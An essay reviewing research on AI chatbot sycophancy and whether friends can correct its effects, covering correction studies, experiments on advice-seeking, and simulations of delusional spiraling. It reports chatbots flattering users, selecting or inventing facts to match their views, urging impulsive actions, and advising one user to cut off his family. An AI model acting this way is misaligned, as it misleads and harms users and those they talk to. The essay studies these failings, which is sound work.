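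Chan and Albarracin had combined how far belief fell after a correction with how much more people still believed the claim than those who had never seen it, which counted against the correction. A score of zero therefore meant that the correction had removed half the error. The two teams agree that corrections lower belief, but disagree about whether to count a correction as a success when much of the false belief survives.

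Both measures matter for offsetting a chatbot's influence. If the man was 50% sure before he consulted the chatbot and 80% sure afterwards, a friend who brings him down to 65% has corrected him but left half of the chatbot's effect in place.

Misinformation can still affect people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence of misinformation. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment in which people read a report of a liquor store robbery. The report first said that police suspected Aboriginal Australians, then retracted this. Most readers remembered the retraction when asked about it. But when explaining why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some of them said the robbers had been speaking an Aboriginal language, which the report never mentioned.

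Misinformation has only a small influence on average after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining effect equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. But corrections were less effective if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had seen it several times, or if the correction came late. All three conditions could apply to someone who trusts a chatbot, returns to it every evening and mentions the matter to a friend at the weekend. Corrections were more effective when they came from the source of the original error, which here would be the chatbot.

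Some real-world corrections reduce false beliefs much less than the averages suggest. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed Facebook posts about Covid-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Some of the false posts had a short comment from another user saying the claim was wrong. These comments lowered belief by between 0.01 and 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and most of the changes were too small to be statistically significant. British participants hardly believed the posts even without the comments, so there was little to correct.

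A correction can also be wrong. In *The Power of the Crowd*, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom and found that users' comments reduced belief in false news, but that comments wrongly casting doubt on true news also reduced belief in it. Readers seemed to treat a critical comment as a warning sign without thinking much about its content. This fits poorly with Mercier and Sperber's view that listeners test each argument, although people scrolling through a feed have less reason to be careful than students facing a new exam. If a man really was in the right, his friend could talk him out of a correct belief.

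Most of these studies measured belief soon after the correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed 6,983 people over time, in which the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks. Altay and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether people act differently once they believe a claim less. For example, the man might admit on the phone that his sister had a point and still not call her.

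### Friends agree too

The argument so far assumes that the other person disagrees, but the man's friend may tell him exactly what the chatbot did. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, when members of a group already share an opinion and have to discuss it anyway, they each offer reasons that nobody tests, and they come away holding the opinion more strongly. Groups that start out divided often end up closer together. The theory therefore supports talking to people who disagree.

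The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) how advisers can come to echo the person they advise even if that person doesn't enjoy flattery. In his model, a manager asks a worker to look into something but can't see how carefully the worker does it. The manager therefore rewards reports that are close to the manager's own impression, since a careful worker's findings and that impression should both be near the truth. But a worker who can guess the manager's impression does better by shifting the report towards it, so the manager learns less of what the worker found. Larger rewards make the worker try harder but also distort more, so a company that wants honest reports may have to accept less effort.

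People who rate a chatbot's replies by how right they sound are in much the same position as this manager, and so is the man on the phone. By the time he finishes his story, his friend knows which answer he hopes for and can expect a difficult evening if the friend gives the other one.

Studies of chief executives suggest that this affects real decisions. Michael McDonald and James Westphal (2003) found that when large American companies performed badly, some chief executives turned more to friends at other companies and to people with backgrounds like their own, and that those who did were less likely to change their company's strategy. Sun Hyun Park, Westphal and Ithai Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues had a higher opinion of their own judgment and were slower to change course when results were poor.

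Neither study was an experiment, and a chief executive who sticks with a strategy may have good reasons that a survey misses. Colleagues also depend on a chief executive for their careers, whereas the man's friend does not depend on him in that way. But the friends in the 2003 study worked elsewhere, so their jobs did not depend on the chief executive either. That makes its result more worrying for people who count on a friend to correct them.

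Close friends may also discuss the same problems at length, return to them repeatedly and dwell on the bad feelings, which the psychologist Amanda Rose (2002) called co-rumination. She surveyed about 600 children and teenagers and found that those who did this more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Rose didn't measure whether their beliefs were accurate, and unhappy teenagers may simply have more problems to discuss. Still, her results suggest that people can feel close to a friend because of conversations that never challenge them.

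Friends who disagree may not say so. In interviews with 102 people in the United Kingdom about WhatsApp and similar apps, researchers found that a strong norm of avoiding conflict made people reluctant to speak up when friends or relatives shared something false.

The Reddit voters in Cheng and colleagues' study were strangers, and may well have been blunter than the writers' own friends. If so, the gap between a chatbot and a friend is smaller than the gap the study measured between chatbots and Reddit voters. Someone who used to take every quarrel to a loyal friend and now takes it to a chatbot may not be corrected much less than before.

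### What a friend has that a stranger lacks

Those who think friends can correct the error can answer that a friend's agreement differs from a chatbot's. A friend may remember that the man had the same quarrel with his sister last spring, or may have heard about the weekend from someone else. Friends also usually have a stake in how things turn out, since anyone who encourages a family feud may have to live with it. None of the studies of correction tested these advantages separately, but several are relevant to them.

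The best evidence concerns the relationship between the person correcting and the person corrected. Drew Margolin and colleagues studied exchanges on Twitter in which someone shared a false rumour, another user corrected it and the first person replied. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, reports that people accepted 73% of corrections when the two users followed each other and 39% when the correction came from a stranger. The sample had only 229 exchanges and left out everyone who ignored the correction. Margolin's explanation, in Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*, is that people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends. That could lead someone to admit a mistake in public without changing what they privately believe.

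Even a very slight tie seems to get people's attention. *Expert Comment* (Mosleh, 2025) describes a field experiment on Twitter in which people were more likely to respond to a correction if the person making it had previously followed them or liked one of their posts. Sharing their politics made no difference on its own, but a follow or like from someone on the other side made strong partisans less likely to respond. *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues) reports that people passed on corrections more often when they had received them from someone close, and that audio messages corrected beliefs better than text or images did.

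People can respond to a correction and pass it on without believing it. These studies show that people listen to friends more readily than to strangers, but not that friends are more often right or speak up more often.

A friend's memory probably helps by letting them remind someone of a correction. Corrections fade, and *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports that simple reminders made their effects last significantly longer. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections lasted longest when they repeated the false headline alongside the true one, largely because people then remembered having been corrected. A friend who asks a fortnight later whether the man has rung his sister yet is giving this kind of reminder. The friend's memory of last spring's quarrel could plausibly help too, but these experiments didn't test that.

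The evidence is mixed on whether having a stake in the answer makes people better critics. The students who would have to sit the exam were good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and a brother who will have to cover the weekends if the quarrel goes on has a similar reason to listen critically. But he also has a reason to want a particular answer. A friend may care mainly about keeping the friendship and so have a reason to agree, as may have happened with the chief executives' friends.

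Other sources of information have the strongest indirect support. In the group experiments, people changed their minds because of the arguments they heard, and they judged who was clever by the arguments rather than judging the arguments by who seemed clever. Chan and Albarracin's earlier meta-analysis found that detailed corrections worked better than brief ones. In the chatbot experiments, what the chatbot left out mattered more than how warm its tone was. However, Altay and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a link to a news organisation's fact-check. Participants could see the headline and source but couldn't open the link, and a headline under a post gives people much less to think about than a conversation does.

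How much a friend can add therefore depends heavily on what the friend knows. A friend who has heard only the man's account can still question his reasoning, but cannot know what he left out.

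## The case that agreement weakens the wish for other people's advice

A friend can only correct someone who raises the matter. The man who quarrelled with his sister might have rung a friend, but he may not feel the need once he has told a chatbot about the quarrel and it has taken his side. If this happens often, sycophancy affects what people believe and also makes them less likely to ask the friends who could correct them, so the quality of those friends' advice matters little. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to chatbots that agreed with them, but this doesn't necessarily mean they wanted their friends' advice any less.

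The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to people's views. The sycophantic version affirmed what participants thought, while a neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

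### Comfort and correction

The researchers first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then to rate how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. Participants valued emotional support (understanding and care) far more from someone close, by 0.77 standard deviations. They also preferred someone close for validation and recognition of their strengths (0.64) and, less strongly, for certainty about what to do next (0.29). But they valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either source.

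Friends act as an outside check mainly by offering a new perspective. But people seem to go to friends more for comfort than for a new perspective, and may get corrected along the way. If a chatbot provides the comfort, they can miss the correction without trying to avoid it.

In the next study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), validation (0.73) and certainty (0.39), but not for information. Agreement therefore added mostly what people look for in friends. The study didn't have anyone talk to a friend, so it doesn't show that the chatbot comforted people as well as a friend would have.

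### Before the call to a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked 592 people to name the person they would normally consult, had them discuss the situation with one of the two AIs, and asked how they expected a conversation with that person to go. People who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood than the other group did, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. Both differences were somewhat larger when the person they named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

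Good advice can also leave someone feeling that they have talked enough. But better information probably doesn't explain the difference, because the sycophantic AI seemed no more informative than the neutral one in the previous study.

By a rough calculation, a shift of 0.26 could prevent one in five calls to a friend. Suppose half of the people who talk to a neutral AI still feel enough need to ring their friend, and that nothing else affects whether they do. The shift would reduce that half to about 40%. The real loss is probably smaller, since people also talk to friends out of habit or because the friend rang first. The study ended with the ratings, so it measured what people expected and not whether they called.

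### Three weeks of agreement

In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI. The analysis covered 1,364 people. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where validation might do harm because the person had done, or was considering, something that might be unwise.

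The results below compare the sycophantic AI with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 smaller |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (−0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (−0.08) |
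| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (0.06) |

By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The smaller preference for friends and family amounted to 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It appeared early and lasted throughout, which suggests a quick change in preference more than a gradual loss of interest in friends.

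The change seemed to come from feeling understood. In a statistical analysis, that feeling accounted for 59% of the effect, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Feeling more certain did not explain the effect. The study did not randomly vary how understood people felt, so the analysis can't prove that this feeling caused the change. If it did, warning people that a chatbot may be mistaken could fail to reduce its main appeal.

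Participants who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Both groups felt about equally understood by other people, so their friends and relatives had apparently not become less understanding. But the sycophantic group felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by people, with a gap of only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think participants' relationships seemed less satisfying in comparison with the chatbot. They had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating more than the one about advice.

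Of the four main outcomes the researchers had named for this study, only the preference for AI over people as advisers clearly changed. People did not see less of others. They were no less intellectually humble, meaning willing to accept that they might be wrong, and a friend's objection is unlikely to have any effect without that willingness. They also did not think themselves better than the average person, although they tended slightly to rate themselves above the particular people in their lives, a difference that was not statistically significant.

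### Added agreement or missing challenge

Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI as their main comparison. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even without being told to, they removed validating language from the neutral AI's replies in a second step.

If a chatbot's agreement itself distorts a belief, a friend has to undo that distortion, but if the harm comes from nobody having raised an objection, the friend only has to raise one and can do so without arguing about what the chatbot said.

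In the three-week study, people who had talked with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people who had talked with the challenging AI, but no more certain than people who had talked with the neutral one. This suggests that the difference in certainty came from a lack of challenge. Much of the difference in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues also came from challenge.

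A further experiment with 1,099 people found the same for quarrels. After one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI, people blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people feel more in the right, but they used somewhat different questions and compared agreement with criticism.

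These findings suggest that the man mostly needs to hear the objection the chatbot didn't make, which a friend could provide. But he may be slightly less inclined to seek it out. Compared with a neutral AI, an AI that agreed with people had a clearer effect on whom they wanted to ask for advice than on what they thought about their problems.

A null result against this neutral AI does not completely rule out an effect of the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. If some participants in this study did the same, the two groups were more alike than the researchers intended, and the study understates the effect of agreement. This is less of a worry because participants' ratings confirmed that the chatbots came across as intended.

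### Whether having friends protected people

Ibrahim and colleagues found in the three-week study that the strength of a participant's social network made no detectable difference to any of the four main outcomes, though people with many close ties should be less affected than those with few if friends buffer against sycophancy. Agreeableness and prior trust in AI advice also made no detectable difference. In the study about talking to a confidant, how close people felt to that person didn't alter the results.

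This counts against the idea that simply having friends is protective, and makes it harder to dismiss the findings as a problem for lonely people. But it leaves open whether friends can correct a belief, because none of the four main outcomes was a belief about the dilemma itself. Three showed no clear effect of sycophancy for friends to offset. The fourth was the preference for AI over people as advisers, and a friend could talk someone out of a mistake without changing that preference.

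Having friends also doesn't mean consulting them. A man with a dozen close friends may tell none of them about the quarrel if he feels he has talked enough. If he does tell one, the friend may agree with him. A measure of his social network would not show whether he told a friend or whether the friend agreed.

The study would probably have missed a partial buffer in any case. Suppose strong networks halved the effect on advice-seeking for half of the participants, so that it was 0.13 standard deviations for them and 0.25 for everyone else. The average would still be about 0.19, as observed. But the difference between the groups would be only 0.12, and an estimate of the difference between two halves of a sample is about twice as uncertain as an estimate for the whole. Relative to its uncertainty, the difference would be only about a third as large as the overall effect, and the statistical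 evidence for the overall effect was not overwhelming.

### Social friction

*Science* published the study by Cheng and colleagues with a commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Perry makes a broader argument for social friction, the discomfort of dealing with people who disagree or want something else. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Perry thinks people who get distorted feedback from chatbots will know less about how to get on with others.

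If so, agreement could weaken outside checks even for people who still talk to their friends. Someone who is no longer used to hearing objections may find a frank friend harder to bear, or take ordinary disagreement as an attack. The three-week study found no loss of intellectual humility, which is some evidence against this, but three weeks is a short time to lose a social skill. Perry's argument is a reasoned prediction that would take years to test, and nobody has done so yet.

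People generally don't seek out disagreement when they have a choice. In the last of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which. Afterward, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These participants tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective.

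Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots. Their participants were deciding about things like taxes and investments, where a wrong answer might cost money and comfort is of little use. Someone with a personal problem may reasonably want comfort first. People who choose an agreeable AI to continue a conversation could also still ask a blunter person later, and 45.4% of participants chose one of the less agreeable chatbots even for the conversation.

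### Instead of people or as well as them

Surveys measure how often people ask AI for advice, but rarely whom they would have asked otherwise. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. About a fifth used AI for personal guidance. Of those, 54% had found it more helpful than family and friends and 30% equally helpful, so at most 16% had found it less helpful.

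American users seem more attached to human company. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of people who use AI for social, emotional or other personal purposes, a group that makes up about 27% of American adults online. Just over half said they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, but 59% would generally rather talk to friends and family. Another 11% would rather talk to AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to others. The British poll asked about helpfulness and the American one about preference, so the same person could find AI more helpful and still prefer to talk to friends.

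In the American survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent gave the example of arguments with a boyfriend about sex, which they had never mentioned to friends. In a case like that, the chatbot's advice doesn't replace a friend's, because there would have been none. In the same survey, 35% thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, so a fair number of users already have some reason to want another opinion.

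*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 68% had asked AI for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had somebody else to ask. Gallup's researchers warned that their data could not show whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

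AI seems to lead some people to skip doctor visits while helping others prepare for them. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 59% of recent users of AI for health information had used it for research before seeing a doctor, and 56% afterwards. Nearly half of those who had used it for health said it made them more confident in talking to a health professional, which could make the professional a better check on what the AI told them. But 14% of recent users said that AI's information had led them to skip a visit in the previous 30 days.

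People who ask AI about mental health are less likely to follow up with a professional than people who ask about physical health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 58% of Americans who had asked AI about mental health did not follow up, compared with 42% of those who had asked about physical health. Many may have had a minor question that didn't need an appointment, and some could not afford one. These figures can't show how many would have seen a professional if the chatbot had been less reassuring.

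In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely than the one-day group. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

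Zhao and colleagues compared having AI with going without, whereas the three-week study compared two styles of AI and found that people with the sycophantic one spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one. The results appear to conflict, but both could be right if people see less of each other because a capable assistant is always available, whether or not it agrees with them. In that case, a less sycophantic chatbot would not bring the lost contact back.

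Most participants in the deactivation experiment used AI mainly for productivity. Asking a colleague for help with a spreadsheet is very different from asking whether one was unfair to one's sister, but the practical request may still matter because the quarrel could come up in the conversation.

### How much a small effect matters

A sceptic could argue that these findings amount to very little. The effects on people's attitudes to their friends were between 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, most of the main outcomes in the long study didn't change, and people spent as much time with others as before. They may have enjoyed the chatbot and said so in a questionnaire without changing how they lived. Friends and family also remained slightly ahead as sources of advice after three weeks of flattery.

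The sceptic's case is strong on the size of the effects but weaker on behaviour. Time spent with others is a poor measure of what people discuss, since the man could spend all Sunday with his friend without mentioning his sister. Participants with the sycophantic AI reported a greater shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot. This is self-reported, but it is more direct evidence about where people seek advice than hours of company are.

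Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is a good reason for a developer or a regulator to take them seriously. It matters less to whether an outside check can work for a particular person, since even in the rough calculation above, four in five people who would have called a friend still did.

The effects could be smaller outside the study, because the researchers required regular conversations and picked topics on which validation was risky, and ordinary users may have fewer such conversations. The effects could also be larger, because the chatbots in the study forgot each conversation when it ended. Users have less to explain to a chatbot that remembers last month's quarrel, and explaining everything from the beginning is part of the effort of calling a friend.

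## The case that the chatbot itself has to change

A friend can help only the people who ask, while a change to a chatbot affects everyone who uses it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed how widely one company's decision can affect people. By OpenAI's account, the update led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

Some researchers argue that precautions on the user's side can't offset the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on what the user believes, even if the user reasons perfectly. Their argument rests mainly on three mathematical models published in the first half of 2026. How well the models' results apply to friends and clinicians depends on the models' assumptions.

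### A user who hears only from the chatbot

Kartik Chandra and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, imagine a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out thinking the two equally likely. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which varies with their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
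2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, such as two of the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply offers whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
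4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule and begins the next round from there.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

The "naive" user assumes every reply is impartial. Each fact shifts this user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one belief or the other, so reaching 99% confidence in the false belief takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, that happens in fewer than one conversation in 100. With a chatbot that always flatters, it happens in about half, because the replies contain no information about vaccines and which belief the user ends up with depends on chance. Even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic, the rate is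 significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misleads some users, but fewer.

Under these settings, a user who is confident enough in the false claim states it so often that the next reply is more likely to support it than to count against it. The table gives the level of confidence at this tipping point, calculated from the settings for a naive user.

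| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No tipping point | No tipping point |
| 30% | 73% | No tipping point |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 53% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

For a chatbot that may invent facts, the tipping point disappears when fewer than about 17% of replies are sycophantic. Users can still go wrong through bad luck, but further conversation then tends to correct them. This is probably the simulation's best argument for changing the chatbot, since a large enough cut in sycophancy would make conversations correct mistakes instead of entrenching them. As a rough estimate for real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a benchmark that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%.

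### Accurate chatbots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, because a sycophantic chatbot can usually find a true fact that supports the user's view. In the simulation, at least one of the two headlines points to the wrong conclusion 64% of the time.

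The other remedy was to warn the user. An "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is while also learning about vaccines. Spirals were much rarer among informed users at every level of sycophancy, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50% the rate fell, because informed users quickly recognised heavy sycophancy. They had more trouble with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented facts, presumably because selection is harder to notice.

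The words "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title overstate the danger to careful reasoners. The high rates are for the naive user, who is wrong about how the chatbot works. Suppose a user starts from even odds and understands the chatbot correctly, except for not knowing its exact level of sycophancy. Averaged over the levels the user thinks possible, this user can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. If it happened more often, 99% confidence would be too high.

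Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds per conversation. When 80% of replies were sycophantic, 44.5% of naive users became deluded. Among informed users, the figure stayed below 0.2% at every level of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase can be small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. At that scale, developers have more reason to act on the risk than an individual user has to worry about it.

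Real users may benefit much less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion. In other studies the paper cites, some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

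### Adding a friend to the simulation

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, with no friend, doctor or library to consult. The model shows that warnings and factual accuracy don't remove all of the risk when a user has no such outside checks, but it can't show that those checks fail.

A rough calculation suggests how much a friend would help. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic and it may invent facts, so that a naive user's tipping point is 60%. A friend who is right 80% of the time tells the user that a claim is false. A user who was 80% sure of the claim drops to 50%, and further conversation with the chatbot will now tend to help. A user who was 99% sure drops only to 96%, and the chatbot will tend to push them back up. Even three such friends, judging independently, would bring that user down only to about 61%, still just above the tipping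 point.

The simulation, extended in this way, supports both asking a friend early and changing the chatbot, since a less sycophantic one would leave more time before a friend's opinion stopped being enough. In the worst cases, the chatbot may also make it harder to get an outside opinion. Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

### Two stable beliefs

Physicists use similar mathematics to describe how a magnet settles into one of two directions. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, apply it to belief. They write H for the logarithm of the odds that a user gives to a delusional view over an objective one, so zero means even odds and a positive number means that the user leans towards the delusion. For a user with no natural lean either way, H changes at the rate

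aH − r(e^H − e^−H).

The first term is feedback from the chatbot, which pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean. Its strength, a, is the product of the chatbot's tendency to echo the user and the user's fondness for flattery. The second term, which r controls, is the user's own tendency to return to uncertainty.

If a is less than 2r, doubt pulls the user back to even odds. Above that threshold, even odds become unstable, and the user ends up convinced of either the delusion or the objective view. A small initial lean can decide which. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, for example, the user settles at about 90% confidence in one or the other.

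Outside evidence adds a steady push towards the objective view. In the same example, a push a little over half as strong as the one needed to end the delusion lowers the user's confidence in it from 90% to 87%. Just short of the needed strength, the user is still about 80% sure. With a slightly stronger push, the delusional state disappears and confidence falls to about 8%. If real beliefs behave like this, a relative whose objections seem to achieve almost nothing may be closer to succeeding than anyone can tell. But if the push stops before the delusional state disappears, the user returns to 90%.

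In Ghosh and colleagues' model, this evidence comes from sources that the chatbot finds online and cites, not from friends. The chatbot therefore controls the evidence that could correct a user's false belief, and if it retrieves only true sources that agree with the user, that evidence becomes another form of feedback. Someone who ignores flattery but trusts citations could still keep the false belief. The chatbot would not select the evidence a friend offers, which is a reason to expect friends to help more than the model allows for.

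Ghosh and colleagues recommend that chatbots draw on well-authenticated sources, and that users check those sources and resist flattery. They also suggest that users test a chatbot by opening several fresh conversations and leaning a slightly different way in each. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence to match, it is probably following the user. The researchers chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data from people, so nobody knows how high the barrier is for a real belief.

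### A friend who takes on the error

Konigsberg adds a friend to the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. The user talks to the chatbot for 50 rounds, then to the friend for ten. The friend starts from even odds, has no information of their own and treats everything the user reports as honest evidence. The user is honest, but describes the world as they now believe it to be.

Konigsberg measures "contagion", which is how much less the friend believes the truth, on average, than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. These are the results for a chatbot whose replies are all sycophantic.

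| User and chatbot | Contagion |
|---|---|
| Naive user, chatbot may invent facts | 11.4 points |
| Informed user, chatbot may invent facts | 9.8 points |
| Naive user, chatbot reports only true facts | 1.6 points |
| Informed user, chatbot reports only true facts | Too small to detect |

Konigsberg concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but hardly their friends, and calls sycophancy an externality. Economists use this word for harm, such as pollution, to people who had no part in causing it.

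A naive user's friend does pick up the error. About half of naive users become convinced of the false claim. A friend who listens to one of them ends up about 65% sure of it on average, as calculated from the model's settings. A man who tells his wife what his chatbot said about vaccines could unintentionally mislead her this way.

The result for informed users is less alarming than it looks, because the contagion is mostly knowledge that the friend never received. An informed user who realises that the chatbot's replies are worthless stays close to 50%, and so, on average, does the friend, who is no worse informed than before the conversation. Had the chatbot been impartial, the user would have learned something and the friend would have reached about 60%. Konigsberg suggests that informed users pass on bias because they sound moderate and listeners don't discount what they say. The simulation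 does not test this explanation, because the simulated friend discounts nobody, however wild their claims.

The simulation doesn't test correction either, because the friend states opinions but never changes the user's mind. Konigsberg expects a more realistic conversation to spread more error, because the user would have more chances to frame and select the evidence. But the friend would also have chances to object, and in the experiments on group reasoning people often changed their minds when somebody objected. The simulated friend is much like a real one who knows only what the man has told them about the quarrel with his sister, but not like one who was there that weekend.

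### What proponents ask of developers

Chandra and colleagues want developers and policymakers to address sycophancy directly instead of relying on factual accuracy or public warnings, and to stop blaming spirals on users' lazy thinking. Konigsberg asks for training that makes models less sycophantic in general, whereas present safeguards mostly deal with particular harmful requests. Konigsberg also asks for rules that make developers bear more of the cost to third parties, and reports that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

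The chat logs of people who became delusional give these demands some support. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep delusions going, and they compare the chatbot to a flywheel. A relative can talk to the user, but that doesn't stop the chatbot from building on its earlier messages.

The content of the chatbot's replies would probably have to change, because neither a more neutral tone nor a label saying that an AI wrote the reply reduced the effect on people's judgment in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

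### How sycophantic the models of late 2026 are

By September 2026 models were still often sycophantic, but a single instruction could make them much less so. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 500 multi-turn conversations. In 390 of them the model had a chance to be sycophantic, and the other 110 tested for the opposite failing, coldness towards a user who deserved warmth.

With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed the sycophancy test in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, and five failed in roughly half or more. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. Nearly all of the remaining failures were mild.

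If these rates could be used as the share of sycophantic replies in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the instruction would take both models from above the 17% threshold to well below it. The comparison is loose, because a benchmark counts failures in conversations designed to provoke them, and the simulation counts replies. But it suggests that a reduction as large as the argument requires is technically possible.

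The instruction also made every model colder. Failure rates on the coldness test rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini, from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone in distress may stop listening to a chatbot that lectures them, or look for a kinder one. But the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and staying warm may not be fixed. Under ordinary instructions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally sycophantic, yet Grok was cold in 26.4% of the relevant conversations and Astra in fewer than 1%.

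Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The company reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of a "wet blanket", meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports that the new model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors but did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on the wet-blanket measure. It scored about the same as recent models on encouraging users' delusions, which Anthropic treats as an extreme form of sycophancy.

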